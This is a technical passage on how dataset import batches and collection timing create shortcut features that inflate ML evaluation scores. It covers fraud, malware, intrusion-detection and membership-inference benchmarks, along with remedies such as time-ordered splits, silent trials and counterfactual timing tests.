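SliceLine would detect a problem with the one-line rule, because the rule wrongly flags 4,000 legitimate payments. With α at 0.95, the slice stamped between 02:00 and 03:00 scores 9.3. But another model could identify the nightly job by its empty device field and flag exactly those 3,040 rows. It would catch 76% of frauds with no false alarms, raising the AUC to 0.88. In live use, that field has nothing to do with fraud, so the model would be as useless as the rule.

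This model makes 960 errors in 100,000 rows, all live frauds that it missed. It makes no errors on the nightly job, which has a SliceLine score of −2.5 and so would never appear in the results. The live rows score 0.03, barely above the whole dataset. In Slice Finder, the difference between live and nightly rows would be statistically significant, but its effect size would be only 0.14, below the usual threshold for a small effect. Both searches reveal less as a model recognises the batch more completely.

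Searching within one class makes the problem much easier to see. Among frauds, the model misses all 960 live ones and none of the 3,040 nightly ones, and the live frauds now have a SliceLine score of 2.85. Plumb and Johnson and their colleagues also searched within a single class, though for other reasons. The search works here only because the company recorded some frauds live. If every fraud had come through the nightly job, the model would make no errors and there would be no weak slice to find.

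Developers should therefore look for suspiciously good slices as well. Slice Finder considers only slices with a higher loss than the rest, but a developer can reverse the comparison, or give SliceLine correct predictions in place of errors. Among the fraud cases, the search would then flag the nightly job's slice, where the model catches every fraud. If the model is nearly perfect on every slice, the overall score will be suspiciously high too.

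Chung and colleagues describe an extension of Slice Finder that could help here. It compares two models by searching for slices where the second has a higher loss than the first. If the second model is trained without the device field and the time stamp, the search returns the rows where those fields helped the first model most. The search would miss the nightly job if the second model could still identify it from another field, such as the record number.

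A batch or subgroup may score suspiciously well for an innocent reason, such as frauds crude enough for any model to catch, so developers need to find out how its rows entered the dataset.

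## Classes collected in different periods, and tests on later data, from 2019

In some datasets, no batch contains both classes, because researchers collected the positive and negative examples in different periods. A malware detector, for example, may learn from malicious programs from one year and harmless programs from another. Scoring it on each year separately would not show whether it had learned to recognise malware or only the year, because each year contains only one class. Computer security researchers responded with rules about which periods the training and test data may come from, which they combined with tests on later data.

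### Malicious and harmless apps from different years

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (*TESSERACT*, 2018) measured how much the choice of periods affects Android malware detectors. They drew 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive, and kept the share of malware near 10%, roughly its share among apps in circulation. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did.

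They tested two published detectors. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as the system functions and web addresses in an app's code. MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses the pattern of calls between functions. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

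| Training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016, same periods for both classes | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the third row, the harmless apps come from a different period than the malware, so a detector can use anything that reveals an app's age to tell them apart. If all the malware is older than a certain Android function, for example, any app in the data that calls the function must be harmless. The experiment still looks like a fair test on later data, because the malware in the test set is newer than the malware in the training set. The scores are 0.19 and 0.33 higher than in the last row, but these differences are only a rough measure of the shortcut, because at least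 one class comes from different months in the two rows.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three constraints:

- Every training app is older than every test app.
- Within each test period, malicious and harmless apps come from the same window of time.
- The share of malware in the test set matches its share in actual use.

The second constraint is the one that concerns import batches. If only the training data violate it, the score is not inflated, but the detector may have learned irrelevant differences between periods. The constraint also applies to random splits. If the two classes come from different years, the score will be too high even as an estimate of how the detector would do if malware never changed.

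The third constraint matters because F1 depends heavily on the share of malware. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware, and their malware and benign apps also came from different periods. With 90% malware in both training and test sets, MaMaDroid still scores 0.96 on later apps. But a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test set, and 0.18 on one with 10% malware.

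The constraints also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published scores. In cross-validation on the new data, DREBIN scored about the same as a neural network that uses the same features. Over the 24 months after training, the network's F1 averaged 0.64, DREBIN's 0.58 and MaMaDroid's 0.32, although DREBIN did better than the network in the first few months.

### Which date defines the period

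*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that met all three constraints and covered the same years. Five detectors still scored consistently higher on one than on the other. The datasets differed in several ways, including the kind of date their creators used to place each app in time.

An app has a creation date, a date when an app store such as Google Play published it, and a date when each archive received it. The creation date corresponds to event time and the date of receipt to import time. Malware authors can easily change the creation date, and newer Android development tools remove it by default. For 430,000 apps that Google Play published between 2021 and 2023, Chow and colleagues compared the month of publication with the month when each of two archives first received the app. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the yearly averages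 ranged from 0.13 to 0.23 for VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, and from 0.24 to 0.76 for AndroZoo. Malicious and harmless apps can therefore come from the same period according to one type of date and from different periods according to another.

The date of import also affects which records are available. One of the two datasets covers apps created between 2014 and 2018. Chow and colleagues resampled it twice, from the archive as it stood in 2019 and as it stood in 2025. The two samples had different mixes of malware families (groups of closely related malicious programs) because old malware had continued to arrive after 2019. Chow and colleagues recommend using publication dates to represent what an app store's users would encounter.

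In the higher-scoring dataset, almost all the harmless apps were available on Google Play, while most of the malware came from an archive called VirusShare. To test the effect of such a difference, Chow and colleagues built new datasets from Google Play and from a group of other sources. The table shows DREBIN's F1 on some of them.

| Training apps | Test apps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Google Play | Both classes from Google Play | 0.78 |
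| Both classes from Google Play | Both classes from other sources | 0.27 |
| One class from Google Play, one from other sources | The same arrangement | 0.90 |
| One class from Google Play, one from other sources | The arrangement reversed | 0.08 |

The second row shows that the sources differ, so a detector loses much of its accuracy on unfamiliar apps even without a shortcut. The further drop to 0.08 shows that the detector had relied on the source. The other four detectors scored between 0.06 and 0.08 in the reversed test. Developers can build the same test for periods if they can find some harmless apps from the same years as the malware and some malware from the same years as the harmless apps. Building this test takes fewer new records than collecting the whole dataset again.

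### Equal numbers of both classes in every week

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a malware dataset that avoids the problem by design. It contains more than 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. For each of the 64 weeks and each of six file types, the team randomly drew equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing. The week of first submission therefore gives no information about the label, and a model that used only the week would have an AUC of 0.5.

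Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, used these files to test whether a model can estimate a file's date of first submission from its content. Researchers without access to VirusTotal would need such an estimate to sort files by date. Raff and Kapoor tried decision trees with 2,567 or 2,568 features and a neural network that reads the raw bytes. They trained these models to predict the date itself, its distance from the date recorded in the file, or only the order of the files.

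None of the methods produced a useful order. A rank correlation is 1 if the order is perfect and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order. The highest correlation on the main test set was 0.10, which came from sorting the files by the compilation date in their headers. The highest on any test set was 0.22, on a set of 605 later files that antivirus products had initially missed. Models that predicted the date directly were off by an average of 149 to 203 days on the main test set.

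These results do not establish that timing traces in programs are too weak for a detector to exploit. All but six of the 539,869 test files were newer than every training file. The main date model placed only 51,061 of them after the end of the training period, so it mostly failed to extend its estimates beyond that period. A detector that uses a batch shortcut has an easier task, because it only has to recognise a period from its training data. Ordering files within 12 weeks is also much harder than distinguishing two classes collected years apart.

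The study also shows that classes matched on one date can still differ on another. The median gap between a file's compilation date and its first submission was 204 days for harmless files and 3,157 days (more than eight years) for malicious ones. Raff and Kapoor called a compilation date obviously bad if it was, for example, zero, later than the first submission, or identical in at least 1,000 files. In the training data, 45% of malicious files and 24% of harmless ones had such a date. Classifying all of these files as malicious would give an AUC of about 0.61 on the training data and 0.58 on the test set.

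A detector could legitimately use some of this difference. Raff and Kapoor list many groups of attackers who falsify dates to hide when they wrote a program or to make it look like its neighbours, and attackers would still do this after the detector is deployed. But harmless programs can also have strange dates, for example when a build process replaces the date so that every build of the same code is identical. Deleting the compilation date would not remove this information, because a model without that column still recognised obviously bad dates with an AUC of 0.99, partly from a feature that gives the time between a file's compilation and its digital signature.

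### Attacks staged one at a time

Network intrusion detectors classify flows (summaries of traffic between two machines) as ordinary or as part of an attack. To get labelled examples, researchers often set up a test network and attack it themselves. If they stage each kind of attack in its own time slot, a model can infer much of the label from the timestamp. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists the time of the first packet among the common columns in such data.

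Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied a dataset of 3.6 million flows from a network of connected devices. Its creators recorded ordinary traffic first and staged seven kinds of attack on the following days, each in its own time window. Most recordings from the attack days also contain ordinary traffic. Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on 55 features of the traffic's behavior, such as volume and packet size, and then added six timestamps. They report the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for ordinary traffic, with the standard deviation over three random splits. LightGBM, the first model in the table, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

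| Model | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 92.6% ± 8.2 | 99.3% ± 0.4 |
| Random forest | 92.6% ± 8.2 | 97.4% ± 1.2 |
| Neural network | 92.6% ± 8.2 | 84.1% ± 13.0 |
| Linear model | 90.6% ± 7.0 | 90.6% ± 7.0 |

Decision trees can split timestamps into intervals. They can classify every flow from days with only ordinary traffic as benign, then use behaviour to distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic on the other days. A linear model gives each timestamp feature a single weight, so it can't isolate several separate time windows.

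LightGBM gained an average of 6.7 points from timestamps, but this is smaller than the spread of its scores without them, and there were only three runs. The spread almost vanished with timestamps, which suggests that they helped mostly on a split where the model did badly using behaviour alone. A timing trace that predicts the label well does not help every model. The neural network did worse with timestamps, largely because its recall for one common kind of attack became erratic.

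Roy and Minu kept each recording session entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This prevents a model from recognising a session, but sessions with the same attack took place in the same time window, so a test session's timestamps resemble those of training sessions with the same label. A time-ordered split would not be a good test either, because the training set would contain no examples of the attacks that came last. In live use, every timestamp would be later than any in the training data, so the trees would treat all new traffic as if it came from the end of the recording period, whatever its behaviour.

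Other metadata can also act as a shortcut. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues showed experimentally that models readily exploit the destination port, a number that indicates which service a connection is trying to reach, and noted that many published models include it. If researchers aimed every attack of one kind at the same service, the port would identify the attack much as its time slot does. In Roy and Minu's data, removing the ports and the details of applications and protocols raised the average score of each of the four models by 1.3 to 4.5 points, though the gains were again smaller than the spread between runs. *Discovering non-metadata contaminant features in intrusion detection datasets* argues that some features other than metadata also bias these datasets heavily, so removing the metadata columns may not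 be enough.

### Texts from before and after a model's training

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People want to use it to detect copyrighted books or test questions in that data, for example. A simple method is to check how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict texts from their training data better than other texts.

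To evaluate such a method, researchers need texts they know were in the training data (members) and texts they know were not (non-members). Because many developers don't disclose their training data, researchers have taken texts from before a model's training as likely members and texts from after it as non-members, so a text's age reveals its label.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well one can tell members from non-members on these benchmarks without using the model. One of their classifiers extracts the dates mentioned in a text and guesses that the text is a member if all the dates fall before a cutoff. Another learns which words are more common in members, using texts that are not in the test set. The table covers the six benchmarks in which members and non-members come from different periods. "Members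 found" is the share of members that a method identifies at a fixed rate of false alarms.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published method | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found, 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal ArXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Research papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | Members found, 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
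| Research papers, February against March 2023 | Members found, 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In WikiMIA, members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking the dates alone found 52.3% of members, more than the best published method. In BookMIA, the non-members are books first published in or after 2023. A classifier might learn authors' names or favourite characters instead of the period, so Das and colleagues repeated the BookMIA test with different authors in the training and test sets. The AUC fell to 0.803, which is well above chance.

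These results do not prove that the published methods detected a text's age, because those methods could also query the model and might have picked up genuine signs of training. The benchmarks cannot show which they detected. Some of the differences in the table are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild the dataset in the fifth row because the original was not public. The benchmarks are still flawed, because a classifier without access to the model should do no better than guessing.

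Narrowing the gap between the periods only partly solved the problem. With papers from adjacent months, the classifier found 2.7% of members when guessing would have found 1%. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a submission deadline that month. The narrow window also limits the benchmark to a small part of the training data.

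Das and colleagues recommend evaluating these methods on models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. Members and non-members then come from the same periods and are assigned at random. Running blood samples in random order works for the same reason. Splitting an existing benchmark at random would not help, because every member would still be older than every non-member.

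### Random splits compared with time-ordered splits

A time-ordered split trains a model on earlier records and tests it on later ones. DREBIN's F1 was 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 on later apps. Both classes came from the same periods in both tests, so a difference in when the classes were collected can't explain the drop. Malware changes over time and comes in families. A random split usually puts relatives of each test program in the training set, but in live use the detector will face new families.

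Related records can inflate a score even when nothing changes over time. When Roy and Minu split individual flows at random instead of keeping sessions together, LightGBM's recall for attacks rose by up to 14 percentage points. The difference in scores between a random and a time-ordered split therefore combines the effects of related records, real change and any shortcut that no longer works, without showing how much each contributes.

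The choice of dates can also affect the result. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the following year. These are two of the detectors' F1 scores, averaged over the test year, on the dataset where detectors had scored lower.

| Test year | DREBIN | MalScan |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

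Someone who tested only on 2018 data would have preferred MalScan. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the split over successive periods and reporting the average and the spread. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, found that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even when developers retrain them.

A split by event time can still give the model information from the future through the labels. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025) studies models that search software for vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit. Someone may discover a vulnerability years after the code was written. A dataset assembled today labels that code as vulnerable, but a model trained before the discovery would have received it labelled as harmless.

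Paramitha and colleagues therefore rebuilt four datasets as they would have looked at successive points in time. They trained five models on the code and labels available up to each point and tested them on those that appeared in the following year. They expected scores to improve as the data grew and the labels became more reliable. They checked this with the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of years and counts how often the later score is higher or lower. Performance went up and down without a consistent trend, and they conclude that most of the models are not learning.

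That conclusion may be too strong. The test code changes every year, so a model could improve while its task becomes harder, and one score a year gives the trend test few data points. But the method used to rebuild the data is useful for any dataset with late labels. In the payments example, with a cutoff of 30 June, a payment from 10 June that investigators confirmed as fraud on 20 August must not count as a known fraud in training. The company can enforce this only if it has stored the event time and the import time separately, because a split on event time alone would include the August label.

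### When later data repeat the error

A time-ordered split reveals a batch shortcut only if the way records enter the dataset changes between the training and test periods. Suppose the payments company trains on June's records and tests on July's, with the same number of payments in both months. The July score of the rule that flags any payment stamped between 02:00 and 03:00 would depend on what happens to the nightly job that month.

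| The nightly job in July | Frauds flagged | Legitimate flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from 02:00 to 03:00 as before | 77% | 4.2% | 0.864 |
| Runs from 04:00 to 05:00 instead | 1% | 4.2% | 0.484 |
| Stamps frauds with the time of the payment | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.5 |

In the first case, the later data reproduce the old score exactly, although the rule is useless on live payments. Retesting in August or September would give the same result. In the second case, the score is slightly below chance because the late frauds have stamps from a different hour. The company may not know that an engineer rescheduled the job, and might conclude that thieves had changed their habits.

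Developers can make the test more informative by checking the import logs for dates when a job, its schedule or its source changed, and splitting the data there. As with the intensive-care models that failed when a hospital changed its record system, a fall in performance at that point does not prove that the model had used the batch to predict the label. If nothing in the import process has changed, no choice of date will make the test more informative.

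Requiring both classes to come from the same window doesn't solve this problem either. The nightly job runs every day, so each day contains frauds and legitimate payments in the usual proportions. Matching the classes by date would leave the association between class and hour intact, and matching them by hour would work only if the company already suspected that the hour was the problem.

### Scoring live cases without acting on them

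In a silent trial, the model scores live cases as they arrive, but nobody sees or acts on the scores. Rosset and colleagues recommended a trial as one way to find leakage. Keeping it silent lets developers measure the model on the cases it would face in use before it affects anyone.

The developers fix the model, the threshold and the measure in advance. For each payment, the system then stores a unique identifier, the score and every feature exactly as the model received it. Investigators continue to work as before. Once the investigators have had time to find most of the frauds, the developers use the identifiers to attach the labels to the stored records and calculate the results.

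Developers need to store the features at the moment of scoring. Suppose the trial covers 100,000 payments, of which 4,000 are fraudulent. When the payments arrive, the frauds are spread evenly over the day, and the rule flags 4.2% of each class, for an AUC of 0.5. If the developers saved only the identifiers and fetched the features from the database two months later, the nightly job would have replaced the stamps on 3,040 of the frauds, and the same rule would again score 0.864 on the same payments.

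To locate the problem, the developers can score the same payments twice, once with the stored features and once with the features that the database holds after the labels have arrived. The payments and labels are the same, so any difference between the two scores must come from changes to the records in between, not from drift. If the scores agree but are both much lower than in the original test, the developers should look for other causes, such as a change in the kinds of fraud.

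The main drawback of a silent trial is the wait for labels. Suppose a useful model catches 60% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate payments. Over the trial it flags 2,400 frauds and 1,920 legitimate payments, a precision of 56%. Just after the trial, the company knows of only 960 frauds. If the model catches known and unknown frauds at the same rate, 576 of the payments it flagged will be known frauds and the other 3,744 will still count as legitimate. Its precision will appear to be 13%, and a company that decided then would reject a good model.

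Joyce and colleagues dealt with a similar delay when they labelled the EMBER2024 files. They collected the first antivirus results within 24 hours of submission and checked each file again at least 90 days later. They found 6,315 malicious files that no product had detected at first. People can take years to discover a software vulnerability, so waiting for every label is impractical in a trial. Developers can set a cutoff date in advance and count only the labels that exist by then, for both the new model and the old one.

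Some labels will never arrive. If investigators look only at payments that customers report or the current system flags, a fraud that only the new model would catch may stay in the records as a legitimate payment. The trial would then count the model's correct alert as a false alarm. The company can reduce this error by also investigating a random sample of payments, including some that only the new model flagged, without telling the investigators which those are. This takes staff time, and it is harder in medicine, where confirming a diagnosis may require an invasive test.

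A small trial can reveal a complete failure. With 50 frauds and 1,200 legitimate payments, a 95% interval around an AUC of 0.5 extends about 0.08 either way, enough to rule out 0.864. At its fraud rate, the company would need 1,250 payments to observe 50 frauds. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 either way would require about 870 frauds, or nearly 22,000 payments. The trial takes longer when positives are rarer. A screening service that finds five cancers per 1,000 women would need to screen 10,000 women to observe 50.

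If the model works, keeping its scores hidden also means that the company lets through frauds it could have stopped, and that a hospital may hold a correct warning about a patient without telling the doctor. Hospitals can limit the risk to patients by running the trial where doctors already review every case, or by agreeing in advance on conditions for ending it early. The company also has to run the model at full scale and store personal data for months without any immediate benefit.

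A silent trial cannot show what happens once people act on the scores. Thieves may change their methods when the company starts to block payments, and doctors may order more tests for patients with high scores, which is the feedback loop that Lasko and colleagues warned about. The company can first use the model on a small share of payments and keep storing the features at the moment of scoring. But once a payment is blocked, the company may never learn whether it was fraudulent, so it has to let a random sample of flagged payments through to keep getting reliable labels.

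## Changing the timing and nothing else, from 2020

A silent trial can take months because the developers have to wait for labels. They can find out sooner whether a model depends on timing by editing the timing of existing records and rescoring them. If a payment's score changes when only its import time has changed, the model is using the import time. This is a counterfactual data test, in which developers change one aspect of a record, keep the rest and compare the model's outputs.

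A model f passes the test if

f(x with time t) = f(x with time t′)

for every record x and all times t and t′ that should not matter. Someone who knows the task has to decide which times those are. The hour when a job loaded a payment should not matter, but the hour when the customer paid might.

### Edits that should and should not change the output

Software engineers call the general method metamorphic testing and have used it since 1998. A tester who does not know the correct output for an input may still know how the outputs for two inputs should relate. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of a function that squares numbers, which should return the same result for x and −x.

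Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this idea to models that process language. Their method, CheckList, includes invariance tests, which make a change that should not affect the prediction. When they replaced place names in tweets to airlines, five sentiment classifiers failed in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases. Adding a random web address or user name, which is more like a stray marker from an import job, produced failures in 7.4% to 24.8% of cases. They could use unlabeled tweets because invariance tests don't need labels.

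A model that gives every payment the same score passes every invariance test, so developers also need edits that should change the output. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. One model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2% on film reviews, and another's fell from 73.2% to 63.3% on a task about which of two events came first. People did about equally well on both sets of reviews, so the edited ones were not simply harder. Gardner and colleagues caution that such a test can show that a model is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can try every possible edit, and this limit also applies to edits to timing.

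In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews to reverse their sentiment, without making unnecessary changes. A neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the originals and 55.7% of the rewritten ones. Training on both raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%.

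Edits that reverse the label can reveal an import shortcut even if nobody knows what trace the import left in the data. Suppose an analyst takes a fraudulent payment imported by the nightly job and changes only the amount, merchant and payment history, until the record describes an ordinary purchase. A model that relies on traces of the job will still flag the payment. But these edits take skill and time. Even film reviews took Kaushik and colleagues' workers about five minutes each to edit.

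Incomplete edits cause a further problem if developers also train on them. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses edits that change only some of the features that matter, which are likely if editors rely on simple patterns. If the analyst always changes the amount but never the merchant, each merchant appears equally often with each label among the edited pairs. Training on these pairs can make the model rely less on the merchant, even though the merchant is a sound predictor.

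### Moving every payment by twelve hours

For a table of payments, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the fields that record or reflect the import, such as the time stamp, the record number and any field that one job leaves empty.
2. Change them in the raw records, before the software has computed any features.
3. Rerun the whole feature pipeline, so that the hour, the weekday and the time since the customer's last payment all follow from the new stamp.
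4. Score the original and edited records with the same model.
5. Report the changes separately for each class and each import batch.

Developers should also score some unchanged records twice, because some models give different outputs for the same input. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests of language models nine times, and only 28% failed every time.

The table shows what happens to the one-line rule from the payments example when the developers move every stamp by twelve hours.

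| Payments | Number | Flagged before | Flagged after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds from the nightly job | 3,040 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Frauds recorded live | 960 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| All frauds | 4,000 | 77% | 1% | 78% |
| Legitimate payments | 96,000 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| All payments | 100,000 | 7.1% | 4.0% | 11.1% |

The rule no longer flags the 7,080 payments originally stamped between 02:00 and 03:00, and it now flags the 4,040 originally stamped between 14:00 and 15:00. These make up 11.1% of all payments, but among frauds 78% of decisions change, and in the nightly job all of them do. Developers should count changed decisions as well as the share of payments flagged, because that share stays the same for live payments even though 8.3% of the decisions change.

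Developers should try shifts of several sizes. Moving every timestamp by exactly 24 hours would change none of the rule's decisions, though it could expose a model that uses the weekday. If the classes come from different years, developers should move the records by years.

To estimate how well the model would do in live use, the developers can give each payment a random time, with every hour equally likely. A uniform shift can't provide this estimate because it moves all the nightly frauds together to another hour. With random times, the rule catches 4.2% of frauds, down from 77%, and flags 4.2% of legitimate payments, so its AUC is 0.5, as in live use. Unlike a uniform shift, random times also change the intervals between a customer's payments, which a model may legitimately use. If the company has stored the event times, it can instead replace each import time with the time of the payment,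 which is the timestamp the record would have had in live use.

### The statistical signature of an invariant model

Developers cannot always edit a record. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives the pattern that a model passing the test must show on unedited data. In the paper's notation, Z is the thing that should not matter, Y is the label and X(z) is the input that would have arisen if Z had been z. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the features or the reverse.

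In the payments data, the label causes the features, since a fraudulent payment looks the way it does because a thief made it. Similarly, a tumour causes the shadow on a scan. In such cases, the scores of an invariant model are independent of import time among records with the same label:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

A model's predictions do not have to be independent of import time overall. A perfect model, which flags every fraud and nothing else, would flag 43.5% of the payments stamped in the loading hour and 0.99% of the others, because most of the frauds have a stamp in that hour. It would still flag 100% of the frauds at every hour. The one-line rule flags all frauds stamped in the loading hour and none stamped at any other time, so it violates the condition as badly as possible. Comparing nightly frauds with live frauds, as in the batch-by-batch scoring, checks for this pattern.

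Now suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applications its officers will approve. An officer reads the application and then decides, so the features cause the label. One branch is lenient and uploads its files weekly, while another is strict and uploads daily, but their applicants are alike. Here the scores of an invariant model have the same distribution in the weekly and daily uploads:

f(X) ⊥ Z.

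Checking only approved applications would be misleading here. The lenient branch approves weaker applications, so even a sound model would score that branch's approved applications lower on average.

If someone instead chose which applications to include partly by outcome and upload schedule, the scores should again be independent of Z among records with the same label. Veitch and colleagues prove this assuming there is no confounding and the association is "purely spurious", meaning that once Z is known, the parts of the input that Z affects add nothing to the prediction. Developers therefore need to know how the dataset came about to choose the right check.

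Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues added an artificial marker to clothing reviews by changing common words, for example "the" to "thexxxxx", and made it correlate with the rating. They trained models with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions, then switched the marker in each review. The first condition is the right one here because the rating causes the text. The penalty based on it reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and lowered accuracy when it was strong enough to work well. In another experiment, on recognising product categories, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to irrelevant edits.

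A model can also satisfy the right condition without being invariant, because the condition only constrains groups of records, not individual ones. Suppose a model flags large frauds in even hours and small frauds in odd hours. If half the frauds in each hour are large, the model always flags half of them, but moving the timestamps by one hour would reverse its decision on every fraud.

Conversely, a sound model can violate the condition. Veitch and colleagues assume that no common cause links Z to the parts of the input that Z does not affect. If investigators mostly confirm large frauds, the nightly job will contain more of them, and a model that relies on size will give its records higher scores. Editing the stamp would leave those scores unchanged, so both checks are worth running when the records allow it.

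### How this differs from shuffling a column

Permutation importance is a common measure of how much a model depends on a feature. The developer shuffles the feature's values across records and measures how much the model's score falls. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) traces these measures to work by Breiman in 2001. If the company shuffles the stamps in the payments data, 7.1% of frauds and 7.1% of legitimate payments end up with a stamp in the loading hour. The rule's AUC falls from 0.864 to 0.5, so the stamp has an importance of 0.364.

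That figure shows that the rule depends on the stamp, but a sound feature such as the amount could have the same importance in another model. Measuring the fall in AUC also requires labels, whereas counting changed decisions does not. Developers usually shuffle one computed feature at a time. The weekday and the time since the last payment still come from the original stamp if they shuffle only the hour. In a counterfactual test, developers edit the raw record, so all three features change together.

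Correlated features can make both tests miss a shortcut. Suppose a model flags any payment that has a stamp in the loading hour or an empty device field, which only the nightly job produces. Moving every stamp by twelve hours changes only 2% of the model's decisions on frauds, because the nightly frauds still have the empty field. Shuffling the stamps lowers its AUC only from 0.864 to 0.853. Moving the stamps and also filling in the device field changes 78% of the decisions on frauds. Developers should therefore change each known trace separately, then all of them together.

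Both tests can also be unreliable when features are correlated, because they can create records unlike any in the training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that shuffling correlated features is misleading when the model is flexible, because the model must make predictions for such records. In the payments data, no record has both an empty device field and an afternoon stamp, so a flexible model's score for that combination could be almost anything.

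*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes three ways to restrict the shuffling to keep the new records closer to the real ones, and reports that they identify the important features much better. But a restriction that allows only combinations already in the dataset would hide the payments shortcut. If the company shuffles stamps only among records with the same status in the device field, every nightly fraud gets another nightly fraud's stamp, which also falls in the loading hour. The AUC stays at 0.864, and the stamp has an importance of zero even though the rule uses only the stamp. A test of timing has to include combinations that are missing from the dataset but will occur in live use, such as frauds with ordinary afternoon stamps and complete device fields.

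### Impossible records and real effects of time

Changing only the import time can create combinations that occur neither in training nor in live use. Suppose a customer paid at 23:00 on Monday and the nightly job loaded the record at 02:10 on Tuesday. Moving the import time back twelve hours puts it at 14:10 on Monday, almost nine hours before the payment. A feature that measures the delay between payment and import would then be negative, which the model has never seen, unless the pipeline rejected the record or set the delay to zero.

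Moving both times back by the same amount avoids the contradiction but leaves the delay between them unchanged, so a model that recognises the job by its long delays would pass the test. To catch such a model, the developers should set the import time equal to the event time, as it would be in live use.

A changed score also does not prove that the model has learned a shortcut. For a live payment, the stamp gives both the event time and the import time, so moving it also changes the apparent hour of payment. If fraud were more common at night, a sound model's scores should change. The company can estimate the real effect of the hour from live records alone. In the example, about 1% of live payments are fraudulent at every hour, so the hour should not affect the score. If the odds of fraud were twice as high at night among live payments, a model could reasonably double them, but a stamp in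 the loading hour multiplies the odds by about 18.5 in the full dataset.

Forcing a model to ignore the hour completely would then discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model does not always do best in the worst case, because it ignores information even when that information would help everywhere. The two models are the same when the association is purely spurious and each value of Z occurs with more than one label.

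### How often generated edits go wrong

Changing one field by hand may not be enough if others depend on it, so researchers have built software that adjusts the rest of the record. *TabChange* (Dahal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) first measures how strongly the field is related to each of the others. If the relationship is weak, it changes only that field. Otherwise, a neural network removes the information about the old value from its internal description of the record and rebuilds the record with the new value.

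They changed age, sex or race in seven datasets and checked the edited records against rules mined from the data. Between 43% and 100% of the records satisfied the rules, depending on the dataset and field. The range was 79% to 100% for an older kind of network and 42% to 100% for a diffusion model, which adds noise to a record and then removes it. The 43% came from credit records, where the software changed only the age because age was weakly related to the other columns. Changing one column alone can therefore produce unrealistic records even when its relationship with each other column is weak.

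Software that learns these relationships could cause a bigger problem with import batches. In the payments data, few records outside the loading hour are frauds. If the company uses the software to move a fraud from the loading hour to the afternoon, the software may also change the amount and merchant to those of a typical afternoon payment, which is legitimate. Even a model that ignores the time would then give the record a lower score, and the company would wrongly conclude that the model had used the time.

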